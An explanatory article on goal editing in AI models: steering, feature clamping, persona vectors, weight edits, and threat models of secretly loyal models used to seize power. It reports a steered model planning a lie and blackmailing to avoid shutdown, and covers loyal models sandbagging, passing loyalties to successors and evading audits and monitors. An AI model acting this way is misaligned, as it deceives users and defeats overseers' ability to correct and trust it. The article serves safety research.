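# Dual-Use Risks of Editing the Goals of AI Systems

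## What editing a model's goals would mean

Goal editing is the proposed practice of changing what an AI system pursues by modifying its internals directly, rather than by rewarding or correcting its behaviour. AI safety researchers have reason to want this ability because training can leave a system with a goal that its developers never intended, and someone who could find and replace that goal could repair the system. The same ability would let someone install a goal that the system's users would reject if they knew about it. Goal editing would therefore clearly be dual-use, meaning that it could serve both protective and harmful purposes.

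Editing a model's goals remains hypothetical because, although researchers can already change a good deal inside a model, nobody can yet reliably choose what it pursues. Understanding why requires some background on how models work and what the word "goal" means.

### Inside a model

Most of the relevant research concerns large language models, programs that read text and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such a model is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and hands a new list to the next:

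```
text → layer 1 → [0.2, −1.3, 0.7, …] → layer 2 → [0.9, 0.4, −0.1, …] → … → next token
```

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer turns one list of numbers into another. They stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the lists themselves, temporary values that the model computes while it processes a particular input. In the notation of *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), the activation after layer 2 is f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ and f₂ are the first two layers and x is the input.

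Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, makes a lasting change to the weights. Steering alters activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In the notation above, an operator inserts an extra step T, so layer 2 receives T(f₁(x)) instead of f₁(x). The original behaviour returns once the operator removes T. A prompt changes only the input x.

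To steer with a purpose, an operator has to know which numbers to alter, and a single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of higher and lower values across the whole list. A direction of this kind is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by the company Anthropic. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

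activation ≈ constant + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each s is the strength of that feature on the current token, which is zero for almost all features. The largest set had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The set included features for landmarks, sarcasm, errors in code and deception. Clamping means holding one of the strengths at a chosen value, whatever the input. Anthropic used it to make a demonstration chatbot that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge.

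A feature for a concept does not by itself amount to a goal. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model would struggle to follow even the plot of a spy novel without a feature for deception.

### What counts as a goal

Here, a goal is a disposition that selects actions across many situations, including situations that appeared in neither training nor testing. This definition excludes learned facts, habits, fixed responses and instructions. Suppose an assistant handles a company's purchasing. It knows that one supplier, Acme, has its warehouse in Leeds, which is a learned fact. It lists suppliers in alphabetical order, which is a habit. Approving any invoice that contains a certain code would be a fixed response, and if someone planted that response and keeps it hidden, it is a backdoor with the code as its trigger. "Prefer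 Acme this week" in the prompt is an instruction, and it lapses when the prompt changes.

A goal of advancing Acme's interests would look different from all of these. It would affect how the assistant compares bids, words a contract and summarises a complaint, and also how it handles tasks that nobody had foreseen. If circumstances changed so that approving Acme's invoices hurt Acme, an assistant with the fixed response would still approve them, while one with the goal would choose a different action that served Acme. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes subtly favouring an entity as very different from reasoning strategically to advance a principal's interests. The principal is the person, company, faction or state whose interests a model advances.

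Researchers have tried to define precisely what it means for a system to have a goal, using either its behaviour or its internal states. MacDermott and colleagues use behaviour, and count a system as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this quantity" predicts its choices well. In their example, the hypothesis that a mouse in a maze is seeking cheese predicts its path if it turns towards the cheese at every junction, but not if it wanders at random. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) uses internal states, and borrows three criteria for an intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The state must exist before the action begins (pre-commitment), allow different means in different settings (plasticity), and last while the action is under way (persistence).

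Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either side can provide an objective measure. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to any goal produces a slightly different one, and a limited set of observations will fit many of these variants equally well. They also imagine a maze with a black hole in place of the cheese. Every path ends in the hole, so an observer can't tell a mouse that is trying to reach it from one that is walking at random.

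The objection has force because "serve the users" and "serve the users unless the chief executive's interests are at stake" produce the same behaviour in nearly every conversation. A test that never puts the users' interests in conflict with the executive's cannot distinguish them. But an editor doesn't need an objective measure of the goal. A description that predicts what the model does in the situations that matter, above all in those conflicts, would be enough. Even then, failure is ambiguous, because a model that does little for its supposed principal may lack the skill rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by first estimating a model's abilities from subtasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them. Most of the models it evaluated were not fully goal-directed, so present systems may not have goals as well defined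 as the word suggests.

### Four conditions for reliable goal editing

Goal editing would be reliable if an editor could locate the goal inside the model, set it to a chosen value, leave the rest of the model intact, and know that the change holds outside of testing. No published method meets all four conditions.

Editing facts is an older practice with similar standards. *SCAN* (2026), a method for making many such edits in succession, uses four: the model gives the new answer when asked directly, gives it when the question is reworded, answers unrelated questions as before, and keeps its general abilities. Even facts are hard to edit. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), methods that spread an edit more widely tended to change more of what they should have left alone, and models answered related questions in line with the edit only 7 to 28% of the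 time. A goal affects far more of a model's behaviour than a fact does, so goals are unlikely to be easier to edit.

The best evidence on locating goals comes from Sen Sharma and colleagues. They gave a 64-layer coding model a written list of small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for where the model encodes its next step. They found it in the output of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Using only that output, they could correctly describe the next step in plain English more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for it began. When they transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++.

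That striking result concerns sub-goals that the prompt spelled out and that lasted for a few lines of code. The model did not store them, but appeared to re-read the task list repeatedly to work out what remained to do. A goal that came from training would have no such list to re-read. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, other heads took over and performance barely fell. It collapsed only when they cut off 250. An editor who changes one copy of a goal may therefore leave working copies elsewhere. A full map of any large model does not seem close either. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internals of models, long aimed mainly to produce such a map, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months.

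Setting a model's goal means more than producing the behaviour that would go with it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) illustrates the difference. In a task where a model had to keep track of a changing state, suitable training gave it something like an editable register. When the researchers altered the stored value, the model applied its next operation to the new value. In the two cases they examined, common steering methods did not produce this kind of edit. Replacing the activation at a single layer with the one the model naturally uses for the target task yielded less than 2% of the gain from replacing it through all the remaining layers. Steering had an effect only at strengths larger than the natural difference between the two tasks. It can evidently push a model towards an answer without changing the state the model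 computes from.

An experiment with a simulated robot bears on the other two conditions. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They left the instruction unchanged but replaced the model's internal features for the word "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". In one scene, the robot then fetched the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs, which swapping random features never made it do. But at the layer where the edit worked best, such swaps typically switched 397 other features on or off, compared with 124 when the word itself is changed. The same method worked in only 8 of 20 runs on the reverse task, fetching from the stove instead of the cabinet, and the researchers had to reapply the edit every time the model chose its next movements. Knowing how to redirect an instruction is useful,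 but this robot had no lasting goal to edit.

Knowing that a change holds outside the test may be the hardest condition to meet, because a badly edited model with a reason to behave well would look the same as a well-edited one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a capable system with the wrong objective may still be compliant and helpful, since that is often useful to it. This is a greater problem for a developer removing a dangerous aim, who needs to know that it is gone everywhere, than for someone planting one, who may be content if it works often enough.

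### One edit, described twice

Suppose that an editor could meet all four conditions, and that a model has a setting that determines whose interests prevail when interests conflict. The editor finds the setting, sees that it favours the company that built the model, and changes it to favour the users and the law. She confirms that the model still translates and writes code as well as before. She then tests it on new conflicts, and it favours the users and the law each time, so most people would call the edit a repair.

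If the editor instead writes "the chief executive" in the same place, she uses the same tool to find the setting and runs the same checks afterwards. She may care even more that the rest of the model stays intact, since a drop in quality could reveal the change. Only the content differs, so any advance on the four conditions helps with both edits. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about the methods developers already use to shape a model's behaviour, calling them "purpose-agnostic tools".

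A technology with both good and bad uses can still favor one over the other. In *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn observes that a knife is both a household appliance and a weapon, but that better walls mostly help defenders and research into what viruses can do mostly helps attackers. Whether goal editing mostly helps defenders or attackers depends on who gets access to models and what others can detect afterwards, and the editing operation itself determines neither.

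### Three uses that cause concern

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a disposition to advance a particular principal's interests and has not disclosed this. The edit for the chief executive becomes a secret loyalty if the company keeps describing the model as a neutral assistant. The concealment is as dangerous as the loyalty, because users, regulators and perhaps most of the company's staff would rely on the model in matters where they would otherwise be cautious.

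An owner or a government can also give a model an open loyalty, which means publicly narrowing its allegiance to one faction. Ball and Hackemann point to China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require its output to accord with "socialist core values". Better detection helps little when the sponsor has already announced the allegiance, so what matters is whether people can refuse the model or choose another.

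The remaining case is a covert objective not tied to any principal. Someone might give a model the hidden goal of holding back a line of research or weakening the security of the code it writes. Because such an edit may benefit nobody in particular, an auditor who looks for favouritism, for example by swapping the names of people and companies and comparing the answers, could miss it.

There are three competing views of these dangers. The first, associated with a report on AI-enabled coups, is that hidden loyalties could help a few people seize power. The second is that the greater danger is open control by owners and governments, which needs no new science and has already begun. Ball and Hackemann supply much of the evidence for this view. The third is that research that makes models easier to understand helps the people who defend them more than it helps those who would tamper with them.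 Hobbhahn's argument suggests this view, although he was weighing safety against more powerful AI, not against planted goals.

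## What feature clamping and later methods have changed in models

The weight each of these views deserves depends partly on what researchers can already change inside a model. The best-known results come from clamping features that a sparse autoencoder found. Many later steering methods also push activations along a chosen direction. Such methods have led models to plan a lie and, in one recent test, to commit blackmail. It is much less clear whether they have ever given a model a goal.

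### The arithmetic of clamping

A sparse autoencoder works on x, the list of activations that a model computes at one layer for one token. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a score for each feature by multiplying every number in x by a learned weight, summing the results and adding a constant. Negative scores become zero. The final score, f(x), is the feature's strength on that token. The decoder then adds up a constant list, b, and each feature's direction d multiplied by its strength, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. With n features in all, training adjusts the autoencoder to keep this quantity small:

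‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The λ term penalizes the use of features, which trains the autoencoder to explain each token with only a few of them. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a feature represents, mainly from the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

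Once an operator has picked a feature, clamping takes one line:

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

Here c is the strength that the operator has chosen. The model carries on computing from x′ instead of x.

Take a toy model whose activations are lists of only two numbers, with b equal to zero. A feature for bridges has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a feature for fog has the direction (1, 0). On some token x is (2.1, 0.9), and the encoder gives bridges a strength of 1 and fog a strength of 1.5. The reconstruction is close, but misses the second number by 0.1:

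x̂ = 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 × (1, 0) = (2.1, 0.8)

Now suppose that the bridge feature never goes above 2 on ordinary text, and the operator clamps it to five times that maximum, so c is 10:

x′ = (2.1, 0.9) + (10 − 1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.5, 8.1)

The clamp is precise in that it changes neither the fog component nor the 0.1 that the autoencoder failed to explain. But the next layer now receives a list nearly five times as large as the original, and probably unlike anything it received in training, so the later effects may not be precise. The operator also applies the clamp to tokens that have nothing to do with bridges, where f(x) is zero and the clamp adds the full 10 units of bridge.

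### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained two smaller autoencoders, with about 1 and 4 million features, alongside the one with 34 million. All three were trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were. The researchers thought that they were probably still orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. Anyone searching for a goal this way therefore could not assume that the autoencoder had a feature for it.

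Clamping the features that the researchers did find had large effects. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Other clamps changed what the model calculated as well as what it talked about. With a feature for addition at 5 times its maximum, the model was shown a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. It gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Turning up a feature for code errors made the model produce an error message for a correct program, while setting it far enough below zero made the model ignore a real bug and give the answer that the program would have produced without it.

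The clamps that came closest to editing goals changed the model's dispositions towards people. With a feature for secrecy clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model used its scratchpad, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, to plan a lie to the user. With a feature for sycophantic praise at the same level, it told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. A feature for hatred and slurs, at 20 times its maximum, made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving. The alternation suggests that the clamp acted alongside the model's trained dispositions without replacing them.

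Clamping could also make the model more honest. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet normally claimed it had, although it had no way to forget. When the researchers clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

Templeton and colleagues write that steering can modify a model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases". The word "stated" matters because a model can describe a goal without acting on it later. They caution that the hatred clamp forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist, so it revealed little about how the model normally behaves. They also say that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety in practice.

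### A fixation compared with a goal

Anthropic kept its demonstration chatbot, "Golden Gate Claude", online for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with fine-tuning and asking a model to play a part.

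A tendency like this would look more like a goal if the model planned for it and found suitable ways to pursue it in new settings. To work as a secret loyalty, the goal would also have to switch on selectively and stay concealed. Golden Gate Claude did poorly on nearly all of these criteria. The advice about the $10 is not clear evidence of planning. Paying the toll does get someone to the bridge, but a tendency to bring up the bridge whatever the question would explain that answer equally well, and it would also explain the love story, which does not help anyone get there. A system with the goal of attracting more visitors to the bridge would sometimes do better to stop mentioning it, for example when a user was clearly tired of the subject. The fixation did carry over to new settings, but only because the clamp acted on every token, and it would have disappeared as soon as an operator removed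 the clamp. It was also obvious in nearly every answer.

The secrecy clamp did better on planning, because the model worked out its lie before telling it. But the lie served no further goal, and the model wrote the plan in its scratchpad, where anyone with access could read it.

Later methods steer models more precisely. Some adjust the steering strength at each token according to the model's activations, so the steered behaviour need not appear everywhere. Steering also need not be continuous. In an experiment on OLMo 3 7B, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only the last token of a prompt could make the model begin with "Sorry" and continue into a refusal without further steering. Brief steering kept most of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability. The effect probably persists because the model's opening words influence the rest of its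 answer. This persistence within a single answer is still far short of a lasting goal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. When researchers strengthened one feature related to desperation, the model resorted to blackmail to preserve itself. Strengthening other, similar-looking desperation features had no effect. The researchers traced the difference to the later features that each one influences. The feature that led to blackmail fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it.

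This is probably the closest steering has come to changing what a model pursues, because the model chose a harmful action to serve a goal. But the scenario already included the threat, the secret and the opportunity, and one scenario can't show that the steered model would protect itself in other ways elsewhere. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary results a colleague shared at a lab meeting.

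The same work shows how hard it is to identify the right feature. The researchers assembled 10 groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each. Only one feature per group affected the model's answer to a given prompt. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions of each feature, and 0.355 when it also had information about the later features that each one influences. An editor who relied on the usual descriptions would therefore often change a feature that accompanies a behaviour without causing it.

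### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to control broad traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers search a large stock of features for one that fits. A persona vector starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, which an automated process uses to produce answers that show the trait and answers that do not. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

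v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

An operator adds a multiple of v to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) tried this for both ends of five standard personality dimensions. In the ratings of all three AI evaluators, each from a different company, the traits became steadily more pronounced as the multiple increased, until they neared a ceiling.

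*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), however, reports an audit of two open models in which the standard procedure could not extract a working direction for some traits. A vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could still bring out such a trait. If an editor searches for a disposition and finds nothing, the procedure may simply have been too weak.

Side effects are a greater problem. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured some that earlier checks had missed. They studied a technique that uses persona vectors during fine-tuning. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on examples that display it, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait. They then remove the vector. Researchers had recommended the technique after earlier evaluations in which models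 kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the researchers raised the steering strength for any given model and trait. But steering against hallucination, the tendency to make things up, had its largest effect on how often the models gave harmful answers. At the highest strength, all three models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, while the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell from 61% to 22% on a Llama model, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% on two Qwen models. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on the Llama model the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

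Some of the large fall may have only reversed earlier damage, because the hallucination examples had weakened the models' refusals. Each result also comes from a single run. Even so, an editor who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed the biggest change in the model. Steering the original models while they ran, without fine-tuning, reduced both traits to below 6%. The answers usually stayed coherent, but for hallucination on the Llama model, coherence fell to 40%.

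### From temporary steering to permanent edits

Steering lasts only while someone intervenes in the running model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, remove that limitation by turning a steering direction into small changes to the weights. They begin by measuring how each attention head, and each neuron in the layers between them, already contributes to the behaviour. Each of these components has a table of weights, W, that turns its input into output. The method adds a simple correction:

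ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

The steering direction v̂ determines what the correction adds to the component's output, k̂ determines which inputs bring it into play, and λ sets its size. To choose λ, the method calculates a number g between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the component's average output already points along the steering direction:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / r

Here t is a threshold and r controls the overall size of the edit. If t is 0.2 and r is 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets a correction of 1, which reinforces it. A component with g = −0.35 gets a correction of −0.5, which weakens its opposing effect. A component with g = 0.1 is unchanged. The method can therefore leave most of the model unchanged, and the calculation takes one step with no further training.

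Sun and colleagues compared this method with three ordinary steering methods on small open models. With performance on unrelated tasks held equal, the method beat the best of the three by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests, 9.8% at preferring true answers and 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning spread across neurons in many layers. Even among fairly simple behaviours, some seem much more localised than others, and there is little reason to expect a goal to be localised.

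None of the three targets is a goal. The advance is that the method produces an ordinary model file, which runs without special equipment or continuing intervention, so anyone who copies the file also copies the edit. The researchers acknowledge that people could use the method to remove safeguards or amplify biases, and that edited models may circulate "without clear provenance". Fine-tuning and data poisoning can also make lasting changes, and they don't require anyone to find a direction inside the model first.

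### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Several groups tested in 2026 whether intervening in a model's activations works better than telling it what to do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model's answers express a chosen concept, and the researchers measured the effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and more. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

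The table gives some of their results for the smaller model on English prompts. Answers receive separate scores from 0 to 2 for how clearly they express the concept, how relevant they are to the question and how fluent they are. The figures show changes from the unaltered model's scores. Those for full fine-tuning cover 13 concepts, and the rest cover 50.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
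|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Learned steering at all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering by a difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Learned steering had the strongest effect, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much as the prompt did. The difference of averages, which is also the basis of persona vectors, did badly, perhaps partly because many of the targets were narrow. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting when the target was broad, but fell well behind as the target became more specific. The strongest steering method in that comparison did best on personality. This pattern is awkward for goal editing, because a goal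 has to apply broadly and still produce specific choices in each case.

Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder can be especially harmful to a model's accuracy. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an automatic version of this method changed behaviour more than a simple prompt, but it reduced accuracy by 19.9 percentage points on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and by 13.5 points on one with 70 billion. Larger models may lose less accuracy, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

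These tests mostly score single answers, but a goal would show up over a series of actions. *RealControlBench* (2026) comes closer to testing for goals because it includes tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. Steering helped in some cases, but no method was consistently best across the three models, and prompting remained hard to beat. A prompt is therefore often the better tool for someone who controls a deployed model and only wants to change what it does. However, steering leaves no instruction in the text for others to find, which is an advantage for someone who wants to hide the change.

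### Where interpretability stands

Finding and setting a goal would probably take a much better understanding of models than these methods require. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned towards nearer-term work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers could measure progress directly. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but urgency also contributed to Anthropic's change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

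Some researchers are more hopeful about fully understanding models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together, which was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders. On this view, which Cammarata offers as a working hypothesis, researchers can understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. If the hypothesis is right, locating whatever drives a behaviour could become considerably easier for an editor with either purpose.

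Anthropic has had more success translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The second copy turns words into activations, as a goal editor would need to, but it was trained to recover activations that the model had already produced, which is very different from installing a lasting aim. The descriptions are already useful for reading models, and before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 they helped reveal cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

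## The view that hidden loyalties could help a few people seize power

Seizing a country has always taken many people, any of whom can refuse. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs some soldiers to follow the order and the rest to stand aside, and a dictator needs officials, police and a population that keeps working. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace the people who might refuse with AI systems that would not. Forethought is an Oxford research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

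More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience them. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter can hardly suggest a coup to them. Davidson and colleagues worry that automation would remove this obstacle. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, which is far beyond the systems that existed when they published in April 2025.

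They identify three risk factors: leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey them alone, AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems. Each makes the others worse. A company head with sole use of the best AI could have it install secret loyalties that outsiders lack the tools to detect. The secretly loyal systems could then work at full capability for that person while deliberately underperforming for everyone else.

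### How a loyalty could spread from one model to many

The scenario that most concerns Forethought starts inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems. Some engineers ask for ethical limits on these systems, but managers decide that limits would slow the work, so the systems carry out any legal instruction. The chief executive then orders them to give the next model a secret loyalty, which may well be legal, and the systems do the technical work without any other human knowing.

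The new model does well in safety tests, and the company uses it to build the next one. The model passes on its loyalty, as does its successor. A few generations later, the company's models are helping to design drones and communication networks for the armed forces. They build the loyalty into these systems too, which work normally until the principal gives an order.

Because each model helps to build the next, a single act of tampering could affect systems that did not exist when it took place. Davidson told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that someone could install a loyalty years before any army automates its forces. Inspecting the drones would then come too late, because the models that designed them would already be loyal to the same person, and the inspectors' AI tools might be too. A worried company could train a new model from scratch under close supervision,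 but it couldn't trust its best AI to help, and without evidence of a problem it would struggle to persuade anyone to accept the delay.

The loyalty has to pass intact and unnoticed through every handover from one model to the next. If each handover has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that five in a row succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per handover, it is about 95%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why someone with this plan would value a dependable way of setting a model's goal.

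Defenders can also look for hidden loyalties at handovers. A loyal model can favour its principal in many ways, but *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that it can reach its successor only through the process that produces the successor. It has to influence the training data, the weights, the design decisions, or the instructions and rewards that shape behaviour. A company can restrict and monitor access to all of these, but this works only if the monitors are sound. If the company uses its own models as monitors, the loyalty may have been passed to them too.

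In 2025, colleagues would probably have noticed an attempt to give a leading model a hidden loyalty, since hundreds of people worked on such a model. Forethought accepts that doing this secretly to a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time, because it required a lot of technical work and the deception would have been easy to discover. But this protection depends on people doing the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly companies are delegating AI research to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, but they review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies.

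The AI systems doing the research might refuse the order, and Forethought recommends training them to do so. But companies also keep versions of their models that will help with anything, mainly for testing. Davidson's impression in April 2025 was that staff at leading companies could get access to one without much difficulty. If the chief executive can switch to a model that complies, the refusal won't prevent the order from being carried out.

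A secret loyalty could also be discovered years after it was installed. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that a company might make a model secretly loyal and someone might invent a better test five years later. If the old weights still exist, that test could expose the scheme. An installer therefore has to defeat future tests or destroy the evidence without arousing suspicion. Davidson thinks uncertainty about future tests could deter a company for most of the period of rapid AI improvement.

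Rival companies might provide the strongest check. If one company's model is secretly loyal to its chief executive, a rival's model probably isn't, so each could examine the other. Davidson suggests an army could let one company's system control a robot and give another company's system the power to shut it down. The check fails if one company gets far ahead, since its rivals' models may be too weak to find loyalties hidden in its models. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one.

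### Narrow and broad loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. It is narrow if the loyalty needs a particular password or signal, and broad if the model looks for opportunities in every interaction. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do to serve the loyalty, from one fixed act to whatever it judges most useful.

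The invented examples below concern a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that made it.

| | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a file contains a certain phrase, the model adds one particular flaw to the login code, which lets the chief executive's staff in. | When a message contains a certain phrase, the model treats the sender as the chief executive, drops its usual limits and works out how to achieve whatever the sender wants. |
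| **Broad activation** | The model looks out for anyone who might be investigating the chief executive, however they describe their work, and always recommends the same law firm, which secretly works for the chief executive. | In every task, the model considers whether it could help the chief executive. It might soften a briefing for a minister or favour an ally for a job, and it does nothing if someone would notice. |

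In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty, which are models they deliberately gave this flaw so they could study it.

Narrow loyalties could still do serious harm. A drone that stops working when it sees a certain marking needs no judgment, and a few thousand of them could decide a battle. But the attacker has to foresee that battle. The example in the top left is an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit someone, and it becomes useless if the company replaces its login system.

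With a broad loyalty, the installer specifies only the aim. The model must identify the principal and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action that would help. This makes some existing defences less useful. For example, the tool Neural Cleanse looks for the unusually short path that a backdoor creates between a trigger and its fixed response, but a broad loyalty may have no trigger or fixed response.

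A model could also acquire a hidden goal by accident in training, and many AI safety researchers worry more about that. Installed loyalties differ in ways that help defenders. They would plausibly serve governments, large companies or powerful individuals, so auditors can list the candidates and test for favouritism towards each one, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. The threat of prison can also deter people from installing a loyalty. If two companies train models in similar ways, the same accidental flaw may appear in both, but someone would need access to both companies to plant the same loyalty.

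On the other hand, someone installing a loyalty can study the auditors' methods, which a training process does not do. Davidson argues that if models could ever hide an accidental goal, they could certainly hide a deliberate one, because its installers would put a large technical effort into making it pass every known test. He expects secret loyalties to become feasible before hidden accidental goals do. His argument is persuasive about concealment, but the installer also has to give the model exactly the intended loyalty, whereas an accidental goal can be dangerous just by being wrong.

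### What reliable goal editing would change

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard broad loyalties as the most severe long-term threat of this kind, but they say current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf. Situational awareness includes knowing whether a conversation is a test.

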